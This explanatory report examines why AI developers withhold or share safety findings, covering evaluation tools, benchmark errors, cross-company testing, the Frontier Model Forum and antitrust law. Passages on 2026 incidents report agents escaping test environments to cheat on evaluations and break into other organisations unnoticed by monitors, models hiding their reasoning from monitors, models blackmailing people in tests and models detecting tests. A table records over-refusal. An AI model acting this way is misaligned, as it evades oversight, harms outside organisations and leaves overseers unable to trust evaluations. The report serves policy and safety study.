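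Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports the scientists' claim that the company held back work showing its own models performing worse than others, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind may have withheld the work on OpenAI, even though publishing it could have given DeepMind an advantage, because it feared that OpenAI would publish DeepMind's flaws in return. If every developer reasons this way, users learn less about the flaws in all of their models.

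The embargo covered strategic papers on generative AI. Safety research was not its stated target, but some of it would still fall under the embargo because it overlaps so much with capability research.

The evidence on OpenAI is thinner. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that much of the company's safety work remains unpublished. He was well placed to know that such work existed, but he did not quantify it. Other accounts are second-hand and anonymous. A former policy researcher said that the approval process had grown more burdensome over several years, and that it was particularly hard to publish a problem without a solution. A former member of the technical staff said that OpenAI's now-disbanded Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish. Both could be right, as they describe different teams at different times.

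Two Anthropic researchers, speaking privately in 2023 and 2025, described their company similarly. The first said that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. The second said that researchers were largely free to publish but that teams weighed a result's usefulness against the work of writing it up. Both still worked there and had reason to present the company well. The point about effort is still believable, because it doesn't flatter their employer and was also the geneticists' most common reason for withholding materials.

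These accounts make it very likely that all three companies have unpublished safety results. They are much weaker evidence of why the companies withheld them, because an employee whose paper is delayed may never learn the real reason.

### Reasons to withhold

A company might keep a finding private for several reasons, and each affects a different kind of work. The remedies below are inferences from these reasons and have not yet been tested on AI companies.

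| Reason | Work most likely to stay private | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Flaws in the company's own model | Running the same tests on every developer's models |
| Commercial value | Safety methods that also improve products | Publishing the result without the full method |
| Legal exposure | Records of harm to users | Legal protection for honest disclosure |
| Misuse | Working methods of attack | Warning affected developers first and publishing later |
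| Lack of time | Small improvements and failed experiments | Paid time and credit for writing up |

A company that tests its model for a flaw and publishes what it finds can look worse than one that never tested. For example, Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude had blackmailed people in tests, and some news coverage treated this as a defect unique to Claude.

Legal risk matters most for research on products in use. Strauss and colleagues point out that outside researchers need companies' detailed logs, which can reveal bias, leaks of private information or manipulation of users. They propose giving approved researchers limited access and protecting companies from some liability in return. They compare this to American banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions and shields them from lawsuits over reports made in good faith.

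The risk of misuse is the strongest public justification for withholding a finding. People can use a step-by-step method for defeating a model's safeguards to cause harm as soon as it is published, so a delay while developers fix the weakness may be better for everyone. But a company worried about embarrassment can also cite misuse, and outsiders who have not seen the finding cannot tell which concern led the company to withhold it.

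### Crash data as a competitive asset

Self-driving cars are a useful comparison for commercial value, because one company's accident record could help every other company avoid the same accident. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of self-driving car companies who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. The researchers wanted to know why companies rarely shared these records, even though tools for sharing them already existed.

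The interviewees regarded knowledge about safety as a private advantage for their companies rather than something that should serve the public. A set of crash records takes a lot of work to assemble, and it reveals how a company's software and data systems work. Even sharing within a company could cause political disputes. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of incentive, so better software for transferring data would not solve the problem.

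Companies had disclosed little more than the rules required. Official reports might give the month of a crash, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt, which is too little to help another company's engineers. The datasets companies released voluntarily were mostly of ordinary driving.

Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, and the interviewees worked with data but may not have decided what to release. Still, one would expect these answers where customers notice safety and pay for it, as in Tsoy's model. Self-driving cars are therefore a better guide to how AI companies treat reliability than to how they treat catastrophic risk.

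Sandhaus and colleagues suggest separating the part of a record that others need from the part that reveals the company's methods. A shared simulator could include a dangerous road situation without revealing how any company's car handles it. AI companies could similarly publish the circumstances in which a model misbehaved while keeping its training private. Other developers would then know where to look for problems, though they might not know how to fix what they find.

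### Reasons to publish

Companies also gain from publishing. Recruitment is probably the most familiar benefit, since researchers who want a scientific reputation need published work. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) tested how much scientists value this by comparing the job offers that individual biologists received at the end of their postdoctoral training. Employers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered lower pay. The pattern appeared only among offers to the same person, because the most able scientists tend to receive both more money and more freedom.

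The biologists Stern studied chose jobs more than twenty years ago, in a market very different from today's market for AI researchers. Nolan describes AI pay packages more typical of professional athletes, and shares that can make early employees extremely rich. A researcher might value publishing as much as the biologists did and still accept secrecy for that much money.

It is hard to tell how much stricter publication rules contributed to Google DeepMind's recent losses of staff. Zeki Data, which analyses the movement of technical staff, told Nolan that the losses coincided with the stricter rules and that the rules may have made Google DeepMind less attractive. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about 2. But the comparison starts almost two years before the *Financial Times*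 report, and current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including low morale and rivals' offers of cash and shares. Of those who left in the most recent year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta and OpenAI had both lost many points in the transparency index, so a wish for openness cannot explain all these moves.

Publishing can also shape the standards others use to judge a company. AI companies' safety papers are cited so often that their choice of problems and tests influences what other researchers study. If a developer releases evaluation software that becomes the usual way to test models, it has helped decide which models count as safe. Releasing the software contributes to the field and also benefits the developer, much as scientific credit benefits a researcher.

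Outside researchers may also find a mistake in a published safety method before the company relies on it in a product. They can do this only if the company releases enough detail for them to repeat the work.

Surveys of AI researchers suggest that they favour openness with some conditions. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the views of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Strong majorities wanted AI safety research to have higher priority and thought that institutions should review work for possible harms before publication. The researchers answered in 2019, before chatbots made publication commercially sensitive. Their support for reviewing harms does not imply support for reviewing work to protect a product, although a company can use one process for both purposes.

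### The intrusions of 2026

*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) describes disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 that their own AI systems had broken into other organisations. If reputation were all that mattered, neither company would have disclosed this.

OpenAI's disclosure was only partly voluntary. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced in July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, from August 2026, describes how OpenAI then traced the attack to its own agents, which had escaped from a test environment to cheat on an evaluation. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret, but it did volunteer the explanation. It said that it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test, and its report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the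 agents were doing.

Anthropic's disclosure looks more voluntary. At the end of July it said that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests in which the models ran without the safety monitoring used on public versions. Gioino does not mention the victims or anyone else exposing the break-ins earlier. But the announcement came only days after OpenAI's admission, when journalists and officials had good reason to ask other developers about similar incidents. The Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April. If Anthropic had known about the break-ins in the spring and told others, OpenAI might have secured its own tests before July. It is unclear from the available accounts when Anthropic first knew.

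In September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training. By then it was under close scrutiny, so silence would have been riskier than before.

Self-interest alone can explain this pattern, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose admitting an incident does a company 30 units of reputational and legal harm, while hiding it does 100 units if somebody else reveals it. The company does better to admit the incident if the chance of exposure is above 30%. An intrusion leaves evidence on the victim's computers, which makes exposure fairly likely. A worrying result from a private experiment leaves evidence only inside the company, so by the same calculation the company does better to stay silent.

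The calculation does not prove that the companies disclosed because they feared exposure. Both may also have had legal duties towards the victims, or wanted to warn others about a shared hazard. Whatever the motive, the disclosures were useful safety findings because they showed developers that an agent under test can reach real systems and that monitoring may fail to catch it.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argued at a briefing in September that the safety evaluations companies publish may not represent how developers use models internally. A system card can accurately describe a model with its safeguards on but include little about what happens when staff run it without them.

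### Who controls an outside report

OpenAI let two non-profit organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack. Few companies give outsiders such access after a serious failure. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, from October 2026, reports that the investigators had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

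OpenAI removed non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They acknowledged that they had made decisions about wording and redaction partly out of concern that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. Investigators who depend on future access have a reason to be accommodating now, like Haeussler and colleagues' biologist, who helps a rival because she may need him later.

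Companies have since argued with evaluators over who controls publication. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed editorial independence. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

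Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval of whole reports, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The contract is the strongest evidence here because it does not depend on anyone's memory or on how a company wants to appear.

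The companies' worry about trade secrets is reasonable, since evaluators who work at several companies could carry methods from one to another. One proposal would stop an evaluator based at one company from working at a rival at the same time. But the rule would also restrict the safety lessons that evaluators could carry between companies. If a company may redact whatever it considers confidential, it can remove the details that readers need to judge a model's risk. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

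In November, employees and other insiders went to the press instead. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, they said that some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. With so many sources, it is unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the problem, but the sources are unnamed and outsiders cannot examine the tests. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Neither company, as quoted, offered the test results that other developers would need to look for the same behaviour in their own models.

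## Evaluation tools and tests of rivals' models

Insiders' warnings about unreleased models are hard to check because outsiders cannot run the companies' private tests. But some developers publish their testing software, and they have better reasons to publish it than to publish the results.

Releasing an evaluation tool is less likely to embarrass a company or help its rivals than releasing a safety finding, because the tool need not reveal how anyone trained a model or how any model scored. The company also gains influence over how others judge models, and outside users can find faults in the tool and write new tests for it.

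Public test questions become less useful when they get into training data. The software that runs a test does not have this problem, so a developer can sensibly publish the software and keep the questions private.

### Inspect

The British government's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a program for building and running tests of AI models and recording the results, in May 2024. Later that year the institute reported more than 50 contributors, including frontier developers, other countries' safety institutes and research organisations. The number has since passed 240, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*.

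Rival companies have worked on the same tool, Inspect, although a count of contributors gives someone who corrected one line the same weight as someone who worked on it for months. It probably helped that Inspect came from a government, because a company that improves it is not improving a competitor's project.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, at first ran all its evaluations on software it had built itself. It switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, and its explanation, *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, lists avoiding duplicated effort among the arguments for the change. METR has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect and contributes code back to Inspect.

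Inspect's licence does not require METR to do this. Inspect has an MIT licence (OpenUK, *Case study UK AI Safety Institute*, 2024), which lets anyone change the code and keep the changes private, so a selfish company could take everyone else's improvements and contribute none of its own. The GNU licence described earlier is stricter.

But a company that keeps a repair to shared code private has to adapt it whenever that code changes. Suppose a company has fixed a fault in Inspect. Submitting the fix would take 4 hours of extra work, while keeping it private would take 1 hour after every new release. From the fifth release onwards, the company is better off having submitted it, even if it cares nothing for other users. This reasoning does not apply to a new test that runs separately, which a company can keep private with no extra work.

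### Petri and Bloom

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing how AI models behave. One AI model, the auditor, plays the users and software in an invented situation, and another, the judge, scores the tested model's behavior. Each test starts from a short written instruction. Anthropic tried the first version's 111 instructions on 14 models.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 instructions to the original 111 in January and invited outsiders to contribute more. Together these made up the entire standard set of 181, so outsiders had apparently added few or none by then, unless some of their ideas were among the 70.

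Petri is a major part of the AI Security Institute's tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic's announcements name no rival developer that uses Petri on its own models. Rivals have an obvious reason to hesitate, since Anthropic also uses the tool to compare its models with theirs. In the January results, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, while xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. Anthropic took some care to be fair, using judges from Google and OpenAI as well as its own.

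Anthropic took less care with *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), released in December. Bloom takes a description of one behaviour, writes many situations that might bring it out, and measures how often it occurs. The published results cover four behaviours in 16 models. Claude models came out best overall, and the judge was also a Claude model. Anthropic had a reason for this choice, since Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with human scores on 40 transcripts (a correlation of 0.86, against 0.47 for GPT-5). But Bloom's developers supplied the human scores, so a sceptical competitor might not be reassured.

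In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said the tool's independence from any AI company would help others see its results as neutral. By giving up control, Anthropic made it easier for rivals to adopt the tool, though it is too early to say whether any will.

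| | Who released it | Who maintains it | Outside contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute, 2024 | The institute and outside contributors | More than 240 contributors, including frontier developers |
| Petri | Anthropic, 2025 | Meridian Labs since May 2026 | Invited, with little sign of any by January 2026 |
| Bloom | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic | None reported in the launch announcement |

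Bloom also reduces the problem of public test questions, because it generates different situations on every run. Anyone who publishes a score should also publish the settings, so that others can repeat the test without using identical questions. A developer could still train a model on thousands of Bloom's situations, and the model might then behave well on Bloom's tests but badly elsewhere. That would take more deliberate effort than training on a list of questions from the internet, which can happen by accident.

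### Who keeps the tools working

A tool needs upkeep after its release to stay useful. Less than four months after launching Petri, Anthropic had to revise it because many capable models could detect that they were being tested and might behave better as a result. The researchers rewrote the instructions and added a filter that sends unrealistic messages back for rewriting. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models detected a test by a median of 47%. Without this work, users could have kept getting results that made models look safer than they were.

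Maintaining a test so that it works with new models is therefore also a public good, but it is easier to neglect than launching the test because it brings less credit.

Inspect Evals, a companion to Inspect, is a collection of more than 200 ready-made tests. Its users include METR, the research organisation RAND and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. Arcadia Impact, which runs the collection, still had to ask for $50,000 on Manifund, a project-funding website, to keep the collection going while it looked for more varied sources of income. Several funders there were keen to help. Some users may also have contributed money or staff time, but together they had not made the work secure.

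Much can also depend on individuals. One developer raised money through Manifund to work on Inspect for two months and stayed for seven. In that time the projects accepted 56 of their changes, including 28 to Inspect and 25 to Inspect Evals. Meridian Labs later based one of its own packages on part of this work.

### Errors in the tests

Somebody also has to check that a benchmark's questions are sound. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had long used to compare their models. A model writes a fix for a real fault in a program, and automatic tests decide whether the fix works. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports on its page about the benchmark that at least 59.4% of these 138 problems had faulty tests that rejected correct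 solutions.

That is about 82 problems, 16% of the whole set, so a flawless programmer could have scored as low as 84%. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

Epoch AI found even more widespread errors in its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Its June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43.

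Errors like these become easier to find as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the failures that someone checking the results would look into. Suppose 10 questions in a set of 100 have the wrong answer in the answer key. A model that solves 30% of the 90 sound questions is marked wrong on 73 questions, only 14% of which are faulty. If it solves 95% of the sound questions, it is marked wrong on about 14 or 15, and more than two-thirds of those are faulty.

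OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for errors, because tests that reject correct answers lower its models' scores. Epoch AI's reputation depends on the quality of its benchmarks. In both cases everyone who used the test benefited from one organisation's work, which makes an audit close to a best-shot good.

But auditing only the problems that models fail cannot reveal tests that are too easy to pass. OpenAI did not examine the other 362 problems in this audit, and a developer has little reason to search for errors that raise its own score. This matters more for safety tests. A developer will probably find a fault that makes its model look dangerous, but it gains nothing commercially from finding one that makes the model look safe. Its competitors may be the most motivated to look for that second kind of fault.

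### The joint evaluation of 2025

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on models that the other had already released. Both published their results on 27 August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in a parallel report (2025).

Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters that work outside the model, because the filters would have interfered with the tests. The models' safety training was unchanged. The results therefore apply to the models themselves, and people using ChatGPT or Claude would have had more protection.

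| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Behaviour tested | Helping with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, hidden sabotage | Obeying the right instructions, resisting attempts to defeat safeguards, making things up, scheming |
| Good results | o3 was about as well behaved as Claude, or better | Claude was slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user contradicted them |
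| Bad results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests | Claude resisted attempts to defeat its safeguards less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70% of questions in tests for made-up answers |

Anthropic and OpenAI each reported findings that did not favour their own models. Bowman and colleagues reported that all the models, including Anthropic's, behaved worryingly in some simulated situations, and that every model except o3 had some trouble with flattery. They also found that Claude models were more successful at hidden sabotage than OpenAI's, although most of that difference came from how well the models could use the test software. OpenAI reported that its automatic grader had made mistakes that hurt Claude's results in one test, and that Claude did about as well as o3 after allowing for them.

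Both companies warned against exact comparisons, with good reason. Anthropic's software suited its own models better, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also could not run tests that required access to the models' private reasoning. Other tests probably favoured the other company's models. OpenAI reused conversations its staff had designed to trip up its own models, and Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known weaknesses, so tests designed around the other company's models might have found more problems.

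The companies' risk was also limited. They exchanged results before publishing, to avoid misunderstandings. By the time they published, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4.1, so each could present the flaws found in its older models as problems it was already fixing. The exercise is good evidence that rivals will publish criticism of each other's released models when both agree to it, but much weaker evidence of what they would do with a damaging result about a model due for launch the next week.

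Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and the testers do not know the other company's models well. They thought releasing test materials openly would reach more people for less effort. Anthropic was already doing this with several of the tests from the exercise. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Petri had been used in the collaboration. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run, but thought common software and standards would make the next round easier.

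### The agreement that may never have existed

On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had discussed making mutual testing legally binding. Each would have had access to the other's commercial models through an API and promised not to keep the other's data. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* noted that the proposed deal excluded unreleased models.

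Reports that drew on this story disagree about what happened to the deal.

| | Status of the agreement |
|---|---|
| SBS News' *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* | Lawyers worked on finalising it early in 2026; a source did not know whether the companies concluded it before the July attack on Hugging Face |
| Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* | Still under negotiation in September, and not presented as complete |
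| Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* | Abandoned for unknown reasons |

None of them reports a signature, and both companies declined to comment. The companies most likely came close to a deal early in the year but did not sign. "Neared", the word The Information used, would be an odd way to describe a completed deal, and the account of lawyers working on the deal early in the year fits poorly with talks still going on in September. Ehsan's claim that the companies abandoned the deal is weaker evidence, because he took it from a podcast's summary of the reporting.

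Ehsan suggests several reasons why a company might walk away. A rival that tests a model learns the model's weaknesses and could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation. The promise not to keep data may have been meant to prevent such copying. A rival's warning would also create a written record that the company knew of a danger, which could be used against it in court if it released the model anyway. Elon Musk, who proposed in September that competitors test each other's models before release, said that the liability in such a case "would be enormous". He meant this as a reason to take the warning seriously, but the liability also gives companies a reason not to ask for one. Anthropic's chief executive has also worried about competition law.

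An agreement between two companies removes part of this problem, since neither has to expose itself first. But it leaves both at a disadvantage to developers who stay out, so Ehsan thinks a rule for everyone would be more stable.

The agreement would have added less than its legal form suggests, because Anthropic had already used Petri and Bloom to test rivals' released models and had published the scores. If the companies had followed the 2025 exercise, the agreement would mainly have added relaxed filters and a chance to discuss the results. It excluded unreleased models, so it would not have let Anthropic examine the model behind the attack on Hugging Face.

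Since September both companies have given that kind of access to organisations that don't sell competing models. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two others, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will be able to examine some unreleased models. At Anthropic, six METR employees have office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks. These evaluators can see far more than a rival could have under the proposed deal, but the companies still choose the evaluators.

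## Agreements to exchange safety information, and competition law

An exchange agreement lets several companies learn from one another, whereas an outside evaluator with access to one company sees only that company's systems. An agreement can also make sharing worthwhile for a company that would otherwise keep its findings private.

### What an agreement changes

In the earlier five-company example, no developer would release its finding alone, yet each would finish 24 ahead if all five released theirs. An agreement gives a company something in return for its contribution. A member that withheld its finding while the other four shared would finish 26 ahead instead of 24. But if the others noticed and ended the exchange, it would lose 24 the next time everyone had a finding to share. If the company looks no further ahead than that, it gains by withholding only when the others have less than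 about an 8% chance of noticing.

An agreement can also reduce what a company loses by sharing, because members can promise to use a finding only for safety and to keep it confidential. If these promises halved the lost advantage, a company in the example would share even if it expected nothing back. A comment on an online forum, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, adds that a company's legal and communications staff might approve sending risk research to other developers more readily than publishing it, because they would worry less about bad publicity.

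But confidentiality turns the finding from a public good into a club good, which university researchers and smaller developers can neither use nor check. If safety depends on the least careful developer, that developer may well be outside the club. Expulsion is also a weak threat when the hazard is shared, because an expelled company stops receiving the other members' findings but, if they keep sharing among themselves, still benefits from every accident they avoid.

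A member can also stay in the club and share very little of what it finds. The others do not know what it has discovered, so they may have almost no chance of noticing. Outsiders see neither the findings nor the messages, so they cannot check.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main agreement of this kind among AI developers dates from March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all members of this industry body had signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing is voluntary, and the agreement covers three kinds of information.

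| Kind of information | Examples |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses in models | Jailbreaks (ways to defeat a model's safeguards), tampering with training data |
| Threats | People trying to break into or manipulate models, and their methods |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; models acting autonomously |

The agreement focuses on national security and public safety, so it probably leaves out problems such as flattery or poor medical advice, which companies also publish little about.

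Recipients may use what they learn only for listed purposes, which include safety research, model evaluations and better safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) presents this restriction as a way to keep the exchange focused on safety. The restriction should also reduce the commercial loss from sharing, but it is hard to enforce because an engineer who learns why a rival's safeguard failed cannot forget it when she next works on a product.

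Little is public about how members use the agreement. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. By May the Forum was crediting the exchange with concrete safety improvements at member companies.

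These statements make it likely that some useful sharing has taken place. But the Forum gave no figures for each member, so two companies could have sent nearly everything and the other four almost nothing. The members also support the Forum, which gives it a reason to describe the exchange favourably. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also found very few public details of how the sharing works.

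The clearest reported use is against distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers. A web article, *Frontier Model Forum*, relays a Bloomberg report that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share methods of detecting distillation by Chinese companies. But the website Just Security cites the lack of a coordinated response to distillation as an example of antitrust fears deterring useful cooperation. Both could be right, since companies can exchange detection methods without agreeing on joint action.

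Distillation is also an easy case for sharing, because it takes business from every company whose model is copied. It creates a safety risk too, since the copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards, as the Forum's director told Congress (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). But cooperation against a common commercial threat is weak evidence that a member would tell its rivals about an embarrassing flaw in its own model.

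The intrusions of 2026 would be a better test. OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to the Forum, and autonomous behaviour was already on its list, so Anthropic could have warned OpenAI privately through the Forum about the break-ins during its tests. The Forum's February and May updates came too early to show whether it did.

The agreement also leaves out many developers. According to Just Security, neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, but in May it still described the exchange as a pilot among its six members.

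### Sharing warnings about cyberattacks

Companies have exchanged cybersecurity information for longer and on a larger scale. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows American companies to exchange technical warnings about cyberattacks, and ways of defending against them, without breaking antitrust law. The Department of Homeland Security runs an automated exchange where any participant can send warnings and receive everyone else's.

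Most participants received data but sent none. The news site Nextgov reported in 2018 that six organisations outside the federal government were sending data, while well over a hundred were receiving it. The department's inspector general found in 2024 that use of the exchange had since fallen sharply, partly because a federal agency had stopped supplying data.

These companies already had the kind of legal protection that some people now want for AI developers, and few of them contributed, though some of the six senders may have passed on warnings from many companies, and many recipients may have had nothing new to report. The Forum's members are few and meet repeatedly, which should make it easier for them to return favours. But they compete directly, whereas a bank and a power company can exchange warnings without helping a rival. An exemption may therefore be useful to AI companies without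 making them share much more.

### Why slowing down together is different

Agreements between competitors are suspect under American antitrust law. The central rule, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Section 1 does not apply to a company that truly acts alone, so a developer may delay its own model for as long as it likes.

Felstead explains that when companies agree to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. Lawyers call such agreements illegal per se. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

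Even without a formal agreement, exchanging some kinds of information can help companies collude. If two developers tell each other their future prices and launch dates, each can charge more or wait longer without worrying that the other will undercut it or launch first.

A safety finding need not contain competitively sensitive information. A description of a new jailbreak helps each recipient improve its own model, and the recipients can still compete on price and speed. Felstead thinks that courts would probably uphold most exchanges of this kind. Sharing unreleased models for testing is harder to defend, because a company that tests a rival's model learns what the rival is about to sell. The cross-testing agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed excluded unreleased models.

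An agreement to slow development restricts what customers can buy. In the formal models, a common rule on speed can make all the companies safer, but a cartel that wanted to keep selling old AI models at high prices could offer the same justification. Felstead examines four forms of pause from a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett. In each, developers stop work when tests reveal that a model has dangerous capabilities.

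| Form of pause | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Developers promise one another to pause if any of their models fails | High, because a court could treat it as an illegal restriction of output |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and pauses if a rival's model fails | Substantial, though objective tests would help the defence |
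| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

Developers could therefore reach nearly the same result lawfully if the government ordered it, and perhaps unlawfully if they arranged it themselves.

### Fear of a lawsuit

Antitrust law could discourage a safety exchange even if courts would eventually approve it. The federal agencies, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, and private parties can win three times their losses. In the five-company example, each company gains 24 from a full exchange. A 5% chance of a lawsuit that costs it 500 would outweigh that gain, because the expected loss is 25.

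It is less clear whether this fear has stopped much sharing. Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 for guidance on what antitrust law permits. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), a shorter version of Felstead's argument, suggests that this fear may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025. But commercial secrecy would explain that equally well, and a company that does not want to share has good reason to blame the law. Six competitors signed the Forum's agreement under the same law, so it has not prevented all exchange of safety findings, though it may have narrowed what companies exchange.

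Felstead's 2025 paper recommends several ways to reduce the uncertainty. One is for Congress to build on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss. Much joint safety testing might already qualify. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and allow outside review.

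Another option is to copy the cybersecurity exemption. Felstead favours a Law Reform Institute draft that would protect companies when they exchange information or assistance to prevent or investigate risks from frontier models. The draft goes further than agency guidance, which would not stop a private party from suing.

Guidance would be quicker, though. Until December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included "safety zones", such as one for companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. The largest AI developers would probably not have qualified, so Felstead proposes new guidelines that specifically address AI safety research. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan. These reviews often take months, according to Just Security, so they are too slow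 for a warning about a flaw that attackers are already using.

### The Banks–Schiff proposal

In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, press release, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The exemption would let companies share information about AI security risks and coordinate their responses.

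To prevent abuse, the bill would require companies to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Companies would also bear the burden of proof and remain liable for price-fixing, dividing up markets and acting in bad faith. Google is among the bill's supporters.

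The bill goes beyond the exemption for sharing information that news reports mainly describe. PolicyRisk's summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, says it would also cover "limited delays or restrictions" in response to defined security risks. A court could halt conduct that harmed competition or increased those risks. An earlier version that Latta offered in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, also covered strategies that involve delay. Existing law gives companies the least protection for such delays and restrictions, and an exemption for them would be the easiest to abuse.

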